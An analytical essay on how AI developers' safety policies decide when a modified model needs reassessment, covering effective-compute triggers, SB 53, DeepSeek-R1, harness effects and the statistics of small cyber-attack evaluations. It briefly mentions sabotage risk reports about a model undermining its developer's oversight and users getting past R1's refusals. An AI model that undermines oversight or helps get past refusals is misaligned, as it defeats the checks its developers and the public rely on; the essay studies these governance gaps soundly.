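In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to identify the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse the model, and show by experiment that the model lacks the necessary skills. Its researchers must try to draw out those skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They test versions without refusal training, since refusals could hide them. Anthropic aims to finish within about a month of a model reaching the standard. If it can't show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, it has to treat the model as having crossed it and apply stricter safeguards.

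If a model is just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer can limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stricter safeguards are in place. This limit partly replaces the old buffer, but the officer does not have to impose it.

The LessWrong post objected that Anthropic's new policy promised to test models "routinely" without saying how often it would make the preliminary assessment. The post called for a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that they didn't understand the objection. If Anthropic checks often, the two wordings have nearly the same effect. But under "routinely", a company that forgot to check could be late without missing a stated deadline.

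### How a test score becomes a multiple of compute

By Anthropic's definition, a pretrained model has K times the effective compute of an earlier baseline model if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have with K times as much training compute. To estimate K, a developer needs to know how scores rise with compute when nothing else changes. It can learn this by training several models of different sizes with the same method and plotting their scores against compute.

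Suppose that each doubling of compute adds about s points to a test score. If a new model scores Δ points more than the baseline, then

K = 2^(Δ/s)

In a hypothetical example, the baseline model scores 52 and each doubling of compute adds four points. The developer trains a successor with twice the compute and better data, and it scores 60. The eight-point gain corresponds to two doublings, so effective compute has risen fourfold. Actual compute accounts for a factor of two, and better data accounts for the other.

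The result depends heavily on the slope, s. If each doubling actually adds five points, the same gain corresponds to only a threefold increase and the rule doesn't apply. If each doubling adds three points, the increase is more than sixfold. Test noise also matters, since with a slope of four, an error of 1.5 points in the measured gain could put K between about 3.1 and 5.2.

A developer also has to combine results from different tests. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. Suppose the successor gains ten points in coding and four in science, and a doubling adds four points in both. With equal weights, the average gain is seven points and K is about 3.4, which is below the trigger. If coding gets two thirds of the weight, the average gain is eight points and K is exactly four. A large gain in one narrow skill, such as planning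 experiments with viruses, could barely change an average across many skills.

Two further problems get worse as models improve. A successor usually lies beyond the largest model on the developer's curve, so the developer has to extend the curve past its data. And once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, further improvement hardly changes its score. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the concept.

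The definition applies to pretrained models, so it leaves out most of what happens after the main training run. When the invented company gave its January model more reinforcement learning in June, the model's effective compute under this definition might not have changed. Only the six-month rule would reliably have required a new assessment after that kind of update, and it would not yet have applied in June, five months after the last assessment. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and better elicitation.

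The six-month rule may also have been the stricter one for models improving through pre-training. In a later version of its policy, Anthropic illustrates a normal rate of progress by combining a threefold yearly increase in computing power with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, which gives a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold, so the six-month rule applies first. The two rules would coincide if effective compute grew sixteenfold per year.

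### Which earlier model to compare with

A developer could apply the fourfold rule honestly and still never reassess a model if it compared each one with the wrong predecessor. For example, five updates that each raise effective compute by a factor of 1.4 would raise it about 5.4-fold in total, but none would meet the threshold if the developer compared each update only with the version just before it.

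| Update | Compared with the last release | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 2 | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 3 | 1.4x | 2.7x |
| 4 | 1.4x | 3.8x |
| 5 | 1.4x | 5.4x |

If the developer compares each update with the last fully assessed model, the fifth update passes the threshold of four times that model's effective compute and triggers a comprehensive assessment. No update would trigger one if the developer compared it only with the previous release. After ten such updates, the model would have about 29 times the original's effective compute, and the developer could still say that no release was notably more capable than the one before.

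Anthropic chose the last comprehensively assessed model as its baseline, which prevents this. But the fourth update, at 3.8 times the baseline, can still be released without a full assessment unless six months have passed. With the twofold interval in METR's example framework, the third update would already trigger a test, though only a light one. A smaller interval catches small updates sooner but makes errors in the estimate matter more. In the invented example above, a doubling is worth only four points, so an error of 1.5 points is more than a third of it.

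Comparing a new model with the last one assessed is harder for a company that sells several sizes of model. If the last comprehensive assessment was of a small, cheap model, the company's next large model will probably look notably more capable even if it has barely improved on the previous large one, and the company will run an unnecessary test. If the last assessment was of the largest model, the small one can improve a great deal without triggering a new assessment. This is usually reasonable, since the company has already assessed something stronger, but a small model trained intensively on one subject may outperform the large one on that subject while trailing it on average.

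A developer can also compare every new model with the same fixed baseline. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". These reports cover the danger that a model undermines its developer's work or oversight. With a fixed baseline, improvements add up across releases, so a developer can't avoid a report by making each one small. Once models have clearly passed the baseline, every new frontier model needs a report, so this kind of rule suits work that a company is willing to repeat for each release.

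### What version 3 put in its place

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new version replaced the two-stage assessment with regular Risk Reports, which cover all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable".

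| | First policy (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | Fourfold effective compute | Fourfold effective compute | "Significantly more capable" |
| Time | Three months | Six months of accumulated improvements | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Baseline | The previous evaluation, by implication | Last comprehensively assessed model | All models with a public risk analysis |
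| What follows | Tests for the next safety level | Comprehensive assessment | Published risk analysis |

Anthropic's baseline for deciding whether a new model is notably more capable seems to have changed during 2026. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary, Anthropic originally compared a new model with those in the previous Risk Report. In May, version 3.3 refined the rules for analyses between reports. Version 3.4 expanded the baseline to include models whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a system card or another public document.

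This brings back part of the problem with small steps. Suppose Anthropic releases the five updates in the table above between two Risk Reports, and each update's system card includes some analysis of biological risk. Under the wording in the summary, Anthropic would compare each update with the model in the last report, and one of them would probably count as significantly more capable. Under version 3.4, each update can become part of the baseline for the next, so perhaps none would count.

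The loss may be small if the analyses that Anthropic had already published are good, because the separate analysis would only add to them. But a system card that reported few new tests and relied on the previous model's results would move the baseline as far as a thorough one. The rule also joins its list of risks with "or", so on a literal reading, a model analysed only for biological risk could count in the baseline even when the concern about its successor is automated AI research.

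The regular Risk Reports limit how long this can go on. A report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, and the next report came out six months after the last, the model could wait almost seven months for its first Risk Report. Under version 2.2, six months of accumulated improvements plus about a month of testing allowed a similar delay.

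The consequences have changed more than the timing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards or restrict a model if it couldn't show that the model was well short of a threshold. Under version 3.4, it has to publish its evaluations, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but it doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. It would still delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead.

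In other respects the new policy covers more than the fourfold rule did. Anthropic says it will keep its practices in line with the safeguards a Risk Report describes, or track and report noteworthy deviations. A weakened filter can therefore come up for review even if the model's weights and abilities are unchanged. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. A product's public release is therefore no longer the only event between reports that can require an analysis.

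### Other developers' criteria

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also used a numerical trigger. OpenAI planned to run evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled during training. The April 2025 version instead describes the kinds of release it covers. Its general test is whether a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address.

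That version covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. These changes count even if they add no training compute. It covers incremental updates and distilled models only if they show unexpected and significant gains in capability.

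The condition for incremental updates is the weakest part of OpenAI's approach. It works if the company runs inexpensive automated tests on every update and investigates unexpected results, but not if it skips the tests because it expects an update to be minor.

OpenAI's test checks a new model against the reasoning in the company's earlier reports, which may not describe the most recent release. In principle, this accounts for small changes that add up. For example, a fifth small update can undermine the original argument that a model can't help a novice build a weapon, even if the model has changed little since the fourth. But someone has to go back to that argument each time, and comparing the new version with the one already on sale is much easier.

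Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. At the ninefold yearly pace in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold increase takes almost ten months, so the three-month rule would have triggered most evaluations. The September 2025 version replaced the compute multiple with a judgement, as Anthropic also did. Under that version, the company reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

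Among the frameworks published in February 2025, Microsoft's kept a fixed interval, with tests of covered models at least every six months and a deeper assessment of any model that showed frontier capabilities. The regular tests were meant to detect gains from fine-tuning and tools, including improvements in other people's techniques while the model itself stays the same. Amazon promised to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their abilities. This allows the company to assess a large update before customers get it, provided that it recognises the update as major.

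### The separate documents for California

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves it to large developers to explain "substantially modified" in a framework they publish. The companies wrote their older policies for another purpose, and those policies use different terms from the statute.

xAI (2025) uses one document for both. It dated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and presents it as the company's approach to significant risks and as compliance with SB 53.

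Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements that exceed or differ from it in separate documents. When it announced its framework for SB 53, Anthropic also repeated its proposals for a federal law, under which companies would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but it didn't define that phrase in the announcement.

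On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

A company that applies two documents can reach different conclusions about the same change. Suppose Anthropic gave all its customers an existing model with a much more powerful set of tools. If it judged capability by the weights alone under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it might conclude that the model was no more capable than before, but the new version might count as substantially modified under its framework for California. Conversely, a much stronger model that only employees use could require a published analysis under the Responsible Scaling Policy but no transparency report under SB 53, because the company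 hasn't deployed it.

The separation also affects enforcement. SB 53 binds a large developer only to the framework it publishes under the law, so California's Attorney General would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, even a stricter one. Anyone checking whether a company had to report an update therefore needs the definition in the compliance document, and can't infer it from "notably" or "significantly more capable" in the voluntary policy.

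### Two releases in February 2026

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, in keeping with its promise to do so for models that clearly exceed Opus 4.5, although the step from 4.5 to 4.6 sounds small.

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it chose not to rely on them alone. Comparing the model with Opus 4.5 gave it a trigger that was easier to apply, because people can often tell that one model is clearly better than another before they can agree on how close either is to replacing a researcher.

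OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February. According to its system card, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyber capability, as a precaution. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards for a higher level of risk to a point release, which a rule covering only new whole-number versions would have missed.

The release also led to a dispute over SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework. The state agency that Fortune contacted would not confirm or deny an investigation.

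The claim remained an allegation, but the dispute shows a difficulty with criteria that companies write for themselves. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous wording and published its clarification in the report on the model whose release was in question. The clarification may have been what the drafters meant all along, but an outsider can't easily tell, and a company that has to interpret "significant" or "notable" shortly before a launch has an interest in the answer. Since SB 53, such a dispute can be about whether a company broke the law, not just whether it kept a voluntary promise.

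### Company discretion and fixed intervals

Anthropic's experience is the best argument against frequent fixed tests. It found that the three-month interval made its teams focus on running evaluations often, at the expense of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Finishing a test slightly late is better than failing to draw out what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and said the delay had let its teams improve how they elicited the model's capabilities.

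However, according to the same disclosure, some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic wrote that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But the employee who answered the LessWrong post said that there had been significant under-elicitation, although the models were far enough from the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation. That defence was reasonable in 2024, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds. A company that relies on its own judgement of the distance has to notice when models get close.

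A second weakness of fixed intervals is that they treat all changes alike. A model that has only gained a new tone of voice gets the same assessment as one that has learned to find software vulnerabilities. A person with discretion can order a test of the more dangerous model immediately. The right time to test also depends on how close the model is to a threshold, which neither a date nor a fourfold multiple takes into account.

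However, the company has an interest in the result. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports that one justification for the 2026 rewrite was that the old policy created a bad incentive. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. The same reasoning applies to the earlier decision that a model is notably more capable, since that decision starts the assessment that could end in a pause.

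A company is less tempted to deny that its new model is significantly more capable if admitting it only means publishing an analysis. It may even want to advertise the improvement. But the admission also achieves less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi writes that the new policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility, and that the move from version 2.2 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He still expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

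Outsiders can also check a date much more easily than a judgement. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will not cover substantive outcomes. A reviewer can see whether seven months have passed between two Risk Reports. But whether a release was significantly more capable than its predecessors is at least partly a question of substance, so the reviewer might only be able to confirm that somebody considered it.

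These arguments are compatible with using both methods, as long as discretion can add assessments but not cancel them. Version 2.2 came close to this. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment of any model, but the policy didn't expressly allow the officer to waive one after a fourfold increase or six months of improvements. Under version 3.4, the Risk Report is due on a fixed schedule, regardless of Anthropic's view of the latest model. For a release between two reports, the company uses its own judgement to decide whether an assessment is needed.

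## Whether small changes can cross a capability threshold unseen

Exempting small changes from reassessment is safe if they have small effects, or if the developer would notice when one has a large effect. Neither condition is certain to hold. Further training that uses a few per cent of the original run's compute has produced very large gains in some skills, and some tests of dangerous ability consist of so few runs that they would probably miss a moderate gain.

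### What cheap changes could add by 2023

Much of the early evidence comes from the study that Williams and colleagues cite on cheap improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that improve different skills, so they converted each improvement into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is

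gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute that went into the original model and C′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to score as well as the improved one.

They used published results rather than running their own experiments. For many techniques, they looked for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger one that didn't. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a minimum for the gain. In one case, researchers had a model with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each maths problem, and fine-tuned a copy of it to pick the best one. This combination beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

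| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
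| Learning from a stronger model's answers | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

The last technique was among the most expensive they costed, and even that took less than a third of the EU's one-third threshold.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, though they trust the general picture. When they estimated one technique's gain by fitting a curve instead of taking a minimum, they got a 1.2 million-fold gain and concluded that the curve was probably wrong. The gains are also often narrow, whereas extra pre-training tends to help with almost everything. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of that skill as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but it gave no gain on many other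 language benchmarks.

The sample also consists of techniques that somebody thought worth publishing, so it shows the gains a small change can produce, not the typical gain. The models were weak enough that even a large benchmark gain did not bring them near a threshold for serious cyberattacks. Software agents from the same period could search a computer's files for a password, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet.

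### DeepSeek-R1

The clearest later case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they took the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it nothing but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Software rewarded correct answers in the required format, then compared each attempt's reward r with the others:

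A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, the model's average score on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7% without more training.

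DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the company went back to the base model and trained a more polished version, R1, in several stages.

The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the costs in hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating fine-tuning data took 5,000. According to the programmer Simon Willison, DeepSeek spent 2,788,000 hours on V3. The whole project therefore added 5.3%, and the run that produced the 62-point rise added 3.6%. A third of V3's hours would be 929,000, so an outside company could have repeated the entire project six times before reaching that line. (The totals leave out preparatory experiments on a smaller model.)

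The EU counts FLOP rather than chip-hours, and by that measure the share was probably smaller still. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million attempts (512 at each of 10,400 steps). Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, generating them and training on them would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the original compute. This rough estimate leaves out the extra compute needed to process very long texts, but most attempts were probably far shorter than the maximum.

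The total also stayed well below 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's presumption of systemic risk would not have applied to DeepSeek itself. The project would have fallen even further below SB 1047's cost threshold. At $2 an hour, it cost $294,000, about 3% of the bill's $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the base model's cost at about $6 million.

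The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The 15.6% score came from a base model that had not yet been trained to answer questions properly. DeepSeek had already released a version of V3 with ordinary post-training, which scored 39.2%.

| Test | V3 with ordinary post-training | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
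| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

R1 improved most in maths and contest programming, where a program can check answers immediately. It improved much less at fixing real software, and DeepSeek says it had little reinforcement learning data for that task.

This pattern suggests which dangerous skills a small amount of reinforcement learning might raise. Hacking resembles contest programming in that a program can check whether an attack on a test computer worked. Checking a plan for growing a virus would take a laboratory. None of the scores above measures a dangerous ability, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that when users get past R1's refusals, its better reasoning can make dangerous plans more workable.

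### Passing the gain on to smaller models

DeepSeek then used about 800,000 sample answers, most of them R1-style reasoning, to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, and each model went through them two or three times. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this fine-tuning used less than 0.1% of the original compute. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the resulting models outperformed the versions that their original developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

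Distillation can therefore be much cheaper than the reinforcement learning that first produced the ability. Unlike reinforcement learning, however, it needs a better model to learn from, so, as Davidson and colleagues point out, it cannot improve the strongest existing model. Its main effect on thresholds is to bring smaller models up to levels that a larger one has already reached, and the company that does this may never have assessed a dangerous model.

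### Whether the ability was already there

A less alarming reading of these results is that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Guo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models "inherently have substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute unlock that potential.

The training method supports this to some extent. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail and earn the same reward, the method has no better attempt to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. For a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%. The method therefore mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

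But what a model can do occasionally changes as training goes on. On another set of maths problems, R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% on the easier levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the run. Early on, the model almost never stopped to reconsider with the word "wait", and it did so commonly only after about 8,000 steps. Whether this habit is a new ability or an old one the model had rarely used is partly a matter of definition, and we can't tell from the scores because they would rise in either case.

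If post-training only brought out existing abilities, a developer could in principle assess a base model once and let that assessment cover every later update. But the testers would have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as anyone who trained it later. For example, a tester who relied on V3's ordinary post-training would have put its maths score at about half of what R1 soon achieved.

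Testers can compensate by letting the base model make many attempts and counting any success. This works for maths problems with known answers, but much less well for a long cyberattack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model can't retry, it will complete the attack about once in 1,300 attempts. The model has the ability in some sense, but few testers would see it, and an attacker could hardly use it. If training raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would complete the attack in 19% of attempts.

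For this reason, I don't think the idea of hidden abilities justifies lighter rules for later changes. A criminal gains more from a model that succeeds one time in five than from one that succeeds one time in 1,300, whether or not the training created anything new. The idea is a better argument for testing base models harder, and it doesn't cover distillation, where a model learns partly from another model.

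### Large gains with no training at all

A new harness can have an even larger effect than cheap training. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

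The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. The two best scores came from different settings for how long the model reasons, so a fair comparison must hold that setting constant.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
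|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A reassessment rule based on training compute would not be triggered by the change of harness, and one based on inference compute would probably not be either. ARC Prize found that the model used 49% fewer tokens with the better harness on the games it solved with both. At maximum effort, the cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000.

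OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score.

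Outsiders can also make such changes. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 and compares this with the model's score of 30.16%. The company is describing its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games. If the claim is roughly right, a developer might not learn of a large gain in its model's performance until another company announced it.

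OpenAI's view is roughly that the better harnesses added nothing and the Standard one held the models back. It already uses its two settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. This makes the problem worse for an assessment that used the weaker harness, because it would have understated what customers could already do. Puzzle games are harmless, and a harness might not improve hacking by as much, but a long attack also depends on remembering what earlier steps revealed.

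### What GPT-5.3-Codex came from

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a point release, as "High" for cyber capability. The evidence that this was a small change crossing a threshold is weaker than the version number suggests.

Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, is easier to trace. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes it as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for agentic coding, in which the model works through long programming tasks by itself, with "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in cybersecurity but below High. Adapting a general model to coding therefore also made it better at hacking, as one might expect, since both depend on understanding software.

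It is less clear how OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a third-party summary of the system card, describes it as combining GPT-5.2-Codex's strength in coding with GPT-5.2's broader knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI could have produced those abilities with more reinforcement learning on the same weights, by merging models or with a new base model, and each would have used a very different amount of compute. The case therefore can't show that a modification using too little compute to trigger a compute rule crossed the capability threshold.

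It's also uncertain whether the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

The gain was no accident, because OpenAI had trained the model to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. A developer that trains for a skill close to a dangerous one has good reason to test for the dangerous skill afterwards. Williams and colleagues warn that a downstream developer can also increase risk unintentionally, by making a legitimate improvement that happens to help with something harmful. That developer may not think to test for the harmful capability.

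### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the results quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

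In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. The checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder, Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before, including the earlier version of Mythos. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates" of what the most advanced models can do.

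Ten runs per version are too few to establish from the rise from three to six that the newer checkpoint was better at "The Last Ones". If the improvement was real, it is the kind of hidden gain that rules on modified models need to catch, because a developer could easily treat a new checkpoint as too minor to reassess.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows why. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes could have fallen on any of the 20 runs. Of the 167,960 ways to place them, 62,120 split the successes between the two sets of ten at least as unevenly as three and six. That gives a p-value of about 0.37, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

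This doesn't show that the checkpoints were equal, either. The results are compatible with anything from a fall in the success rate of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. If the true rate had doubled from 30% to 60%, two sets of ten runs would have shown a significant difference only about one time in eight.

If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", the combined record is 3 successes in 20 for the earlier checkpoint and 9 in 20 for the later one. The p-value then falls to about 0.08, which makes a real improvement more likely but is still not conclusive. The comparison also assumes that AISI tested both checkpoints under the same conditions. The Decoder reproduces a chart in which the newest models' progress rises steeply after a million tokens, so a larger token allowance for the later checkpoint could explain part of the gap.

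If a company's threshold is that a model can complete such an attack at all, a single success shows that the model has crossed it. Failures are much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 failures and no successes.

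### How many runs it takes

The number of runs that each version needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of the old and new versions.

| Old rate | New rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | About 40 |
| 30% | 50% | About 90 |
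| 30% | 40% | About 350 |
| 30% | 35% | About 1,400 |

Halving the difference in success rates that a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of runs it needs. Telling a 30% success rate from a 40% one on "The Last Ones" would take about 700 attempts at an attack that would occupy an expert for 20 hours, and the developer would need about 350 more attempts for the next update.

One way to detect small gains with fewer runs is to record how many of the 32 steps the model completes, rather than only whether it finishes. If the steps were independent, a rise in the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the rate of full completions from 30% to 60%. Each run provides information about many steps, so a change in reliability would show up sooner in the step counts than in the number of completed attacks.

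Small changes are easier to detect on question-and-answer tests if evaluators give both versions the same questions and look only at those where the results differ. Suppose the old version gets 160 of 400 questions right and the new one 176. As two separate scores, 40% and 44% are statistically indistinguishable. But if the new version got 28 questions right that the old one got wrong, and got only 12 wrong that the old one got right, the p-value for the difference is about 0.02.

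Even so, frequent testing creates its own errors. A developer that checks 20 unrelated skills after an update, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. If it demands stronger evidence to avoid false alarms, it will miss more real gains. Small steps can also look like noise when viewed one at a time. Davidson and colleagues describe how AlphaCode's developers added six improvements in turn to their early coding model. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the steps appeared slightly harmful, but the six together nearly doubled the score.

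With tests this imprecise, whether a model is reassessed depends largely on what the developer assumes when the result is unclear. If its policy requires reassessment only after it finds a significant gain, ten runs will rarely trigger one, and the developer has a reason to keep its tests small. If it instead requires reassessment unless the developer can rule out a gain above some size, small tests lead to more work, and the developer has a reason to run larger ones. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

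A change can also go unseen because nobody tests the modified model. A company that fine-tunes another company's published weights may have no duty to look for dangerous abilities and no earlier results to compare with. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of real harm from downstream changes "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because it's hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and note that the media tend to report misuse without asking whether anyone had modified the model. The scarcity is only weak evidence that such harm has been uncommon so far, because few people can detect it.

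### Safety margins

A developer that can't detect small gains can act before a model reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", where protective measures start at a level of ability below the one the developer considers hazardous. The buffer has to cover both the error in the current test and any improvements people make before the next one.

When a test has few runs, random error can take up the whole safety margin, leaving no room for later gains in capability. Suppose a company considers a 50% success rate on a simulated attack dangerous, and applies its safeguards once a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. About 5% of the time, a model whose true success rate is 50% will succeed in two or fewer runs, and the company will not apply the safeguards. If the company accepts that risk, it needs the whole 20-point margin to allow for test error. With 100 runs, it would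 need only about 8 points for the same risk, leaving 12 for later improvements.

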